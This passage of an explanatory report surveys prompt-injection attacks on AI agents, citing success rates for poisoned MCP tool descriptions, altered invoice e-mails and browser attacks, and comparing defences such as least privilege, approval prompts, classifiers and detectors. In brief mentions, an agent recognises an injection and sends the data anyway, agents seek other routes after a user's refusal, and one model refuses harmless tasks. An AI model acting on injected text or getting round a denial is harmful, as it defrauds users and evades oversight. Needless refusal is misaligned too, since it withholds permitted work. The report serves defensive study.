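| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely cause of this ranking is how much each company invests in training its models to resist attacks. Size and age don't explain it. Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but attacks succeeded 43.7% of the time against Mistral Large 3, compared with 21.6% against its predecessor. The score for Fable 5 leaves out runs in which the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model answered. Counting all of those runs as successful attacks would raise the score to 13.5%, but an attacker gains nothing from a blocked request.

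Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only 10 runs, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway.

Nine of the 12 set-ups had average rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed because of how they handle tools, and none of them had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions:

- **Pydantic AI (16.6%)** refuses to load two tools with the same name. This blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied the name of an honest tool.
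- **AG2 (4.6%)** rarely completed the outgoing call, although the model still asked for it.
- **smolagents (34.4%)** presents tools to the model as pieces of program code. The researchers suspect that this sidesteps training based on the usual format.

The averages are similar, but the set-up has a larger effect on some individual models. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate varied by 36.5 points across the nine similar set-ups, so developers should test the exact combination of model and set-up they plan to use.

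The frameworks' makers mostly regard checking tool descriptions as not their responsibility. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The maintainers of MCP's official library said the application should review tool calls. Microsoft replied that AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Each position is defensible, but together they leave the model as the main safeguard.

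### Differences between finished products

A finished product can add approval prompts, warnings and file restrictions that a framework lacks. Huang and colleagues tested seven products in November 2025 with four poisoned tools. The tools tried to make the agent read sensitive files, keep a log of the user's activity, show a disguised link, or download and run a script. "Partial" means that the attack ran with warnings or limits:

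| Product | Sensitive files | Activity log | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

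Of the 28 outcomes, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. In some of the safe cases, the model refused to read the files or fetch the script. Others were safe because of the product's design. Claude Code and Gemini CLI run in a text terminal, where the attack could not produce a disguised link. Continue showed the link, but the user could see the real address by hovering over it.

The journal version of this work, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), concludes that the choice of product matters more than the choice of model. This conclusion seems to contradict the study of frameworks, and the evidence for it is thin. The article describes every product except Gemini CLI as running Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the earlier paper's list of versions shows that Cursor ran several models at its default setting and Langflow ran Claude Opus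 4.

Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue give the clearest comparison because Sonnet 4.5 is the only model listed for each. Between them, they had nine safe outcomes, three partial ones and no unsafe ones. So the product made some difference even with the same model, but the largest gap in the table, between Cursor and the rest, may come partly from Cursor's models. All seven products have changed since the tests, so the results describe only the versions tested.

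### Coding, browsing and graphical interfaces

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how often attacks succeed against its own models. In early 2026, VentureBeat singled out the company for breaking these rates down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in good results, though outsiders helped build some of the tests.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. Digital Applied (2026) quotes higher attack success rates for later models, 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5, in tests with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 may have been easier to mislead than Opus 4.6, or the test may have become harder, so rates from different system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models) don't form a reliable trend.

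**Graphical interfaces.** When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A firm that saw only the coding result would badly misjudge how vulnerable the model is.

**Browsers.** Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser with an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, the rate was zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

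Results since then have improved or at least held steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document.

The available comparisons for OpenAI's and Google's models come mostly from outside tests and older versions. In a 2025 test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded up to 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

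### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding (*p* = 1%) and an attacker tries 100 times (*k* = 100), there is about a 63% chance that at least one attack succeeds (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>).

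Real attempts are rarely independent. The next table compares the formula with measured rates from Gray Swan's 2025 test (Opus 4.5), Anthropic's test of graphical interfaces (Opus 4.6), and a newer benchmark (Opus 4.8 and Opus 5):

| Model | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
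| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always worked in 5 out of 100 scenarios and never worked in the other 95, its success rate would be 5% whether it was tried once or a hundred times. Real scenarios are less extreme, but repeated attempts still bring diminishing returns once the attack has succeeded in the easy ones.

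Other factors can raise or lower the rate. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better on later attempts. Sending the same text again may achieve nothing if the model tends to respond the same way. A defender may also notice the failures and block the sender, though blocking works less well when the attempts come from many people, as in the Freysa contest.

The results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. It replaced an older benchmark that could barely distinguish between Claude models because they had become so good at it.

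A success rate of 0.2% is low enough to make an attack on one particular firm unattractive, but an attacker who doesn't care which firm pays can try many. Someone who sent one e-mail to each of 10,000 firms with such an agent would succeed about 20 times on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. This estimate assumes that the attacks are as good as those in the benchmark and that the agents are as exposed as the ones tested.

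### What a test can miss

A model may resist a published attack because its developer trained it on similar examples. Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques and acknowledge that this could explain part of a low score. In the original AgentDojo tests, choosing the best of four wordings for each task raised the success rate by 10% over using the best single wording for every task. Tests with a fixed list of attacks therefore tend to underestimate how often an attacker who adapts would succeed.

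**An agent can seem safe because it is too weak to carry out an attack.** Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed. Testers can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If it fails at that too, its failure to complete the injected version is little evidence that it can resist attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well their agents worked without poisoned tools, so AG2's low attack success rate could be partly because it completes few calls of any kind. This explanation fits Claude Opus 4.8 less well, because in 223 runs it explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description.

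AgentDojo counts an attack on its simulated bank as successful once the money has moved, and it doesn't simulate fraud checks or calls to the supplier to verify a payment. In practice, a bank might stop the payment or an employee might refuse to approve it, so an attack success rate of 10% doesn't mean that a firm would lose money in 10% of attacks.

**Most tests are short.** The first version of AgentDojo didn't cover a user who gives the agent several tasks in one conversation. In such a conversation, injected text could tell the agent to wait until a later task provides the tool the attack needs. Shaikh and Montaruli also tested only single requests. A firm can't learn much from either result about an assistant that reads mail for months and saves notes to its memory.

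The measured success rate can depend on how a study defines success. MCPTox, an earlier benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers, counted an attack as successful when the model produced the tool call the attacker wanted, without checking whether the call did any harm. Its highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Shaikh and Montaruli's study required more evidence, and its highest rate for any model was 49.7%. The two studies also used different models and attacks, so the stricter definition explains at most part of the gap.

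### Attacks in the field

Calculating a success rate for real attacks would require knowing how many agents read an injected text, how many acted on it, and how many did harm as a result. Public reports rarely give any of these numbers. Huang and colleagues cite Microsoft's security response centre, which calls indirect prompt injection one of the most common techniques in real incidents. A firm can't infer its own agent's chance of failing from how common a technique is among known incidents.

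Security companies can count *detections*, which are cases where their software flags a suspicious text or action. A detection is not a successful attack. Before anyone loses money, the agent has to read the text, the model has to follow it, and the resulting tool call has to get past the application, the bank and any person who checks it. A malicious instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder, for example, would count as a detection even if it caused no loss.

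Some detections are false alarms. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran a simple scanner over 125 harmless tool descriptions, it flagged nine, mostly because they mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason. When attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If 100 out of a million e-mails contain an injection, and a scanner catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will report about 10,100 detections, and 99% of them will be false.

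The number of detections may rise because attackers are more active, but also because the company has gained customers or improved its scanner, or because researchers are testing more systems. Detections per thousand agents would be more informative than the total, and the share of detected texts that led to a tool call would be better still.

Counts of detections also leave out attacks that nobody noticed, or that a firm reported as ordinary invoice fraud without mentioning an agent.

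## How can an agent's permissions be limited?

The standard way to limit an agent's permissions is to follow the principle of *least privilege*. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, states that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage a program can do, whether or not it works as intended. For example, an attacker who takes over a program that can read only one folder can read only that folder.

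A developer can work out in advance which privileges an ordinary program needs. A payroll program, for example, makes the same few kinds of request every month. An agent has no fixed job. The firm's assistant may have to pay an invoice at nine o'clock and compare two years of heating bills at ten, and whoever sets its permissions doesn't know about either request beforehand. The simplest option is to grant every permission that any task might need. Otherwise the firm has to give up some uses of the assistant or set its permissions again for each task.

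### Narrower permissions for the invoice assistant

Here is what giving up some uses could look like:

| Tool | Broad grant | Narrow grant | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | The whole mailbox | Messages in the invoices folder | Invoices that someone filed in the wrong place |
| `read_file` | Every document the employee can open | The invoice folder, read-only | Checking a price against a contract |
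| `list_transactions` | All accounts, all years | One account, the last 90 days | Yearly comparisons, and spotting older duplicates |
| `send_payment` | Any payee, any amount | Payees in the firm's supplier register, up to €2,000, once per invoice | New suppliers, larger bills and instalments |
| `run_command` | Anything the employee could run | Three approved scripts | Any analysis that nobody planned for |

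The narrow payment rule would stop the attack through the supplier's altered e-mail, because the attacker's account number isn't in the register. It would work even if the model followed every instruction in the e-mail. The €2,000 limit would not stop the attack, since the attacker wants only €1,200.

The firm now depends on its register, so the assistant must not be able to edit it, even through `run_command`.

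### Credentials, roles and sessions

A firm can also use a credential that lasts for only one task. When the employee asks for the payment, a small program could get a token that permits one payment of up to €1,200 to that supplier and expires after ten minutes. The bank enforces these limits, so a misled model can't exceed them, and a thief who finds the token an hour later can't use it. But the bank has to offer tokens that narrow, and the program has to take the account number from the register, not from the model.

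Another option is to separate reading from writing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, suggests roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". At the firm, one agent would read e-mails and find invoice numbers, and another would make payments without receiving any e-mails. The reading agent should pass on only the invoice number, so that the paying agent has to look up the supplier's account in the register.

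Meta's Agents Rule of Two applies a similar separation to sessions. An unsupervised agent shouldn't combine all three of untrusted text, private data and the power to act in one session. The firm could remove the untrusted text by letting the assistant make payments based only on records that staff have typed in. Or it could remove the power to act by letting the assistant read everything but only prepare payments for a person to send.

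A developer can follow the rule with existing software by choosing which tools to load in each session. But injected text in the assistant's memory or in a saved file can carry over into a session that seems free of untrusted text. The rule is a heuristic for designers, so it has no success rate to compare with those of the technical proposals.

### A check on every call

Saltzer and Schroeder also called for *complete mediation*, which means checking every access against the rules, not only the first one. A developer can do this for an agent by putting a program between the model and its tools. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes such a program. The model can only propose an action. The program compares the proposal with its rules, asks the user when the rules require it, runs the action, and records what happened.

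The firm's rule for payments might be:

```text
allow send_payment if
    the account number matches the supplier register
    and the amount is at most 2,000 EUR
    and no earlier payment has the same invoice number
otherwise ask a person
```

Ordinary code can make all three comparisons, so this step doesn't need a model that injected text could mislead. Jin and colleagues don't offer a formal guarantee of safety, and the quality of the rules limits how well the check works.

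The timing of permission checks also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only when the agent starts. An attacker who compromises one of its components can keep using the old "allow" decision, reach account-management functions, and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Any system that stores such decisions without rechecking them has the same weakness.

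### Permissions drawn from the user's request

A fixed rule allows the same payments every day, whatever the employee has asked for. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose deriving narrower permissions from each request:

1. A gateway takes the user's own message and leaves out attachments, e-mails and tool outputs.
2. A model or a set of rules turns the message into a short-lived *certificate*, which states the kind of action, what it may affect, and any limits.
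3. The gateway hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover. If the user asks for a summary of some records, the agent doesn't get the tool for exporting them.
4. The gateway checks the arguments of each call. If the user asked for an entry of 23.50, it rejects a call that would create one of 2,350.
5. The user's ordinary permissions still apply, so a mistaken certificate can't grant anything new.

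The second step is the weak point. Zhu and Wang tested three open-weight models, which correctly identified the broad kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact resources that the request covered in only 18% to 58%. If a model identifies "create an entry" but omits the amount, the certificate it produces can't stop an entry with an inflated amount.

The researchers then ran the whole system 306 times on synthetic tasks. In 198 of these runs, the request was ambiguous or someone was attacking the agent. The system accepted 40 unsafe actions (20%) as drafts for a person to review, but carried out none of them. In 24 of the 40 cases, the attack had inflated an amount and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak.

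The underlying gateway, rather than the certificates, may be why no unsafe actions were executed. It already turned risky actions into drafts, and it also executed nothing unsafe in a separate scripted test without certificates. Zhu and Wang didn't test the three models without certificates.

The system was also not very useful. In the 108 harmless runs, it never completed the task without a review, and only 36 runs produced a draft. The models wrote malformed calls in 67 of the other 72, so more capable models might do much better. A stricter check of the limits would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts, but it would also have cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. The researchers designed that check after seeing the failures, so it might do worse on new tasks.

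At the firm, the employee's request contains the supplier's name and an amount of €1,200 but no account number. A certificate could therefore stop a payment of €12,000. The gateway would still need the supplier register to catch the altered account.

### Permissions that shrink along a chain

A sequence of calls can do something forbidden even if each call is allowed. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches public figures from the web, summarises both, and e-mails the summary to a distribution list. The assistant is allowed to use all four tools, but the summary draws on salary data that was meant for internal use.

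ChainCaps is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. It gives every piece of data a *budget*, the set of places where that data may still go. When a tool *t* turns the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the budget of the output is:

B(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ B(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ B(*x*ₖ)

Pass(*t*) is the widest budget that the tool's output may have, and ∩ keeps only the destinations that appear in every set. If the salaries may appear only on the user's screen, while the web figures may also be e-mailed, the summary of both may appear only on the screen. More processing can't restore permission to e-mail it, because an intersection never adds destinations.

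The proxy can't detect which parts of its context a model used to write a call, so ChainCaps treats every call as depending on all of them. This is safe, but it also blocks legitimate calls. If the firm decided that text from e-mails may never determine a payment, an assistant that had read the supplier's message couldn't pay any invoice in that session, even a genuine one, without a signed one-time exception. Resetting the budget between tasks reduced false positives on difficult harmless tasks from 45% to 20%.

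Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks. ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The researchers chose tasks that exposed this problem, so the success rates without ChainCaps don't describe ordinary use. Many of the remaining failures involved scripts and shell commands, which can move data without the proxy detecting it.

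These results also depend on good *manifests*, the files that state what each tool reads and where it can send data. In a separate comparison, ChainCaps blocked every attack with manifests written by experts, 90.9% with manifests written using a checklist, and only 27.3% with naive manifests. With the naive manifests, agents also finished only half of the harmless tasks. A firm that adds a new MCP server would need someone to write a good manifest for it, and a dishonest server could describe its own tools falsely.

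*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a related monitor, which tracks the sources a file came from and compares each action with the user's original restrictions. When the monitor could block actions automatically, unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attack runs with one small model, and from 58 to 7 with another. The number of harmless tasks completed fell by four out of 120 with each model. The drop was larger when the monitor couldn't observe every step and blocked all uncertain cases, which reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

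### What a person can judge from an approval prompt

An approval prompt lets a person decide whether to permit an action once the agent has chosen exactly what to do. This works even when nobody could predict what the task would require, provided the person can judge the action from what the prompt shows.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which reveals little if the command starts a script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

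Hossain and colleagues measured how much improving approval prompts helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. In the paper's main example, a user lets an agent send an external auditor "summary totals only", but injected text leads the agent to put raw invoice rows in the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the final request looks wrong.

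Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

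Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last two prompts contained the same facts, and the difference between them could be due to chance. After adjustment, the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse at work, where nearly every request is legitimate and they have less reason to be suspicious.

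### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would also approve most of them, and these rates don't prove that users are careless.

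In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt during a coding session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts, and the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would not harm them. People are probably more careful with their own systems. But the low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, since they were just as low at the start.

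A similar decline may occur in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed code from GitHub's Copilot agent became 9.1 percentage points more likely to approve it. Better code could explain some of this increase, but many of the reviewers also became more lenient towards other agents, which suggests that their habits changed too.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Supervising by interruption can work for editing code, but it can't stop a payment that has already gone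 out.

### Rules that users set in advance

Standing rules should reduce the number of prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

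Users in one group approved each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the others to the user. Users in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who set their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 39.6% compared with 59.6% in the first group and 53.9% in the second. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, while the first group approved 40.3%. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel the assistant was already under control, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

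The difference from the second group wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted the help.

The software also has to determine which tools a rule covers. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their descriptions. It missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. All the descriptions were honest, but a dishonest provider could presumably do more damage by describing a deletion tool as something harmless.

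### Letting a classifier approve routine actions

In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier the default way to approve actions in Claude Code for individual and team plans. Fixed rules still allow simple actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. The classifier, a separate model, checks most other actions before they run. If it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

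This second model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool outputs because they may contain injected text, and removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision.

The check has two stages. A fast filter first blocks anything doubtful, and a slower stage with more reasoning then reconsiders what the filter blocked. Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

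| Test | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

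The classifier did better in later tests. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, helped Anthropic find and fix weaknesses, which lowered the miss rate on its synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

This design doesn't suit the firm's invoice payment. The classifier would receive the employee's request to pay €1,200 and a call that pays €1,200 to some account. Without the tool outputs, it couldn't detect whether the account number came from the genuine invoice or the altered e-mail, so it would have to approve both payments or block both. It would need the supplier register to distinguish them.

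### Which actions should still need a person?

A classifier that misses some dangerous actions is much easier to accept for file edits, which a developer can usually undo, than for payments. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Asking only about irreversible actions also leaves more time to review each one. Suppose the assistant makes 200 calls a day, three of which are payments. The median decision time for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study was 33 seconds. At that rate, reviewing every call would take nearly two hours, while reviewing only the payments would take less than two minutes.

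Even with fewer prompts, employees may not pay attention to each one. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. The firm should keep its fixed payment rules and use approval as an extra check. The prompt should show the account number next to the one in the supplier register and clearly warn if they differ, because the employee is unlikely to remember the right number.

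A refusal also has to apply to every way of getting the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request. If the employee refuses a payment, the assistant shouldn't be able to make it with a system command instead.

### What the official guidance recommends

In its May 2026 guidance on MCP, the NSA criticises both unannounced changes to approved servers and gaps in how the protocol handles permissions. MCP has no standard way to exchange the user's role and its permissions when a client connects to a server. The specification also leaves token renewal and revocation to developers.

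The NSA recommends choosing MCP servers that are still maintained and keeping an inventory of them. It advises firms to separate tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data, and to check that arguments have expected values as well as the right format. Firms should also sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time, so that an attacker can't resend an old payment request. The agency also advises scanning the network for unauthorised MCP servers.

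*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the NSA announced on 30 April 2026, covers agents in general and is more cautious. It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which seems to rule out paying invoices. In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent took these actions under its own identity.

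The agencies recommend starting an agent with little access and extending it gradually. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own privileges, and any authority it delegates should expire. A person should approve high-stakes actions, while approval by several agents can be enough for moderate-stakes ones.

Much of this advice is older than agents, and the evidence that it works for them varies:

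| Recommendation | General security practice | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Give each role only the tools it needs | Least privilege | Removed privilege escalation in Nandy's test of six agents |
| Check permissions at every call | Complete mediation | Fewer successful attacks in tests by Jiang and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues |
| Have a person approve high-stakes actions | Long-standing practice for large payments | Mixed: better prompts help, but people still approve many unsafe requests |
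| Have several agents approve moderate-stakes actions | Resembles approval by two employees | Unclear: agents that read the same injected text may make the same mistake |
| Sign messages, keep inventories, scan networks | Routine practice | Mostly carried over, because MCP servers are ordinary software |

The NSA's document cites research and incidents to support its concerns, but it doesn't report tests of its recommendations. The lack of testing matters more for human approval than for an inventory of servers, because a firm may grant broader permissions if it expects a person to catch the agent's mistakes. An inventory takes little effort and is useful in any case.

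### Logs and revocation

After a wrong payment, the firm needs to find out how the attacker's account number got into the call, which the bank's record can't show. The NSA recommends logging every call with its exact arguments, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the output. For the €1,200 payment, the firm would also want a record of the employee's request, the rule that allowed the payment, and what the approval prompt showed. A hash can confirm that a saved e-mail is the one the model read, but it can't recover a deleted one.

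The agent shouldn't be able to change these records. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a malicious insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs. They also warn that agent logs can be long and repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find. The firm's logs would contain bank details and private messages, so access to them should also be limited.

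If the log shows a problem, the firm must be able to withdraw the agent's permissions. This is difficult when several agents share a key, because revoking it stops all of them. The agencies recommend a separate identity for each agent and a registry of approved agents and keys, so that services can refuse any that aren't listed. They also suggest restricting permissions automatically after unexpected behaviour. For example, the firm's gateway could suspend `send_payment` after one attempt to pay an unknown account.

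Revoking an agent's access token may not take effect immediately. Some services check with the issuer that a token is still valid, but others accept any correctly signed token until it expires. Short-lived tokens limit this delay to minutes, but they can't reverse a payment the bank has already sent.

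## Can injected instructions be stopped?

Narrow permissions limit the damage once injected text has misled an agent. Developers also try to prevent the text from misleading the agent at all, and their methods promise different things:

| Method | What it promises | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to ignore instructions from tools | Attacks succeed less often | An unfamiliar attack may work |
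| Detect suspicious text and remove it | Fewer injections reach the model | The detector misses some attacks and flags some honest text |
| Design the system so that untrusted text can't influence certain choices | Those choices are safe even if a model obeys every injection | Untrusted text can still influence everything else |

Only the design approach offers a guarantee, and only for the choices the design covers. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models.

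### Training the model

Training a model to give tool output less authority than its user's message costs the user no effort, and the agent keeps its usual loop. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how well five models resisted attacks with no other defence. They adapted AgentDojo so that several agents share the tools, and ran 949 attacks on each model:

| Model | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
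|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |

The models differ in more than their training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed so few tasks that it may have been too weak to carry out the attacks. GPT-5.5's score of zero is better evidence that a capable model can resist them, though the researchers warn against reading it as general immunity. Models can also be too cautious, as when Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

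### Detecting suspicious text

A detector examines text before the agent acts on it. Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, published a detector for poisoned tool descriptions. It works in two steps:

1. A language model reads the tool's code and summarises what the code does.
2. The model compares this summary with the tool's description. If the description contains an instruction that the code doesn't support, the detector flags the tool.

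For example, the code of `list_transactions` only fetches entries from the bank, so a description that also included an instruction to collect files would not match the code.

The researchers tested the detector on 503 tools, all with harmless code. They had injected instructions into the descriptions of 377 and left the other 126 unchanged. With the best of five models, Qwen3-14B, the detector was right 93.8% of the time. It missed 3.5% of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the unchanged ones. The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flagged every tool would have scored 75%.

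Detection was much more accurate when the model had a tool's code as well as its description. Given only the descriptions, the smaller Qwen3-8B flagged every poisoned tool but also 91.3% of the unpoisoned ones. With the code, it flagged only 9.5% of the unpoisoned tools and missed 7.4% of the poisoned ones. Another detector that used only descriptions had a false-alarm rate of 1.6% but missed 60.7% of the attacks.

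If 5.5% of tools were poisoned, as in the survey of open-source MCP servers, a firm that checked 1,000 tools would get about 53 correct warnings and 120 false ones. The false-alarm rate might be lower for real software, because most of the false alarms came from test tools whose simplified code did less than described.

The method needs the tool's code, which the operator of a remote server may not publish. It also checks only whether the description is consistent with the code, so a harmful tool passes if its description accurately states what it does.

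Other detectors work on tool outputs. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a filter in which a second language model removes suspicious instructions from each output before the agent reads it. They compared it with an older detector on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% |
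| Older detector | 8.0% | 41.5% |
| Filter | 0.0% | 74.1% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues took their filter's perfect score as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. On another benchmark, attacks got past the filter 16.3% of the time, partly because that benchmark counts some harmless tool calls as attacks. Several published defences did worse against attackers who adapted to them, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*.

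### Two models instead of one

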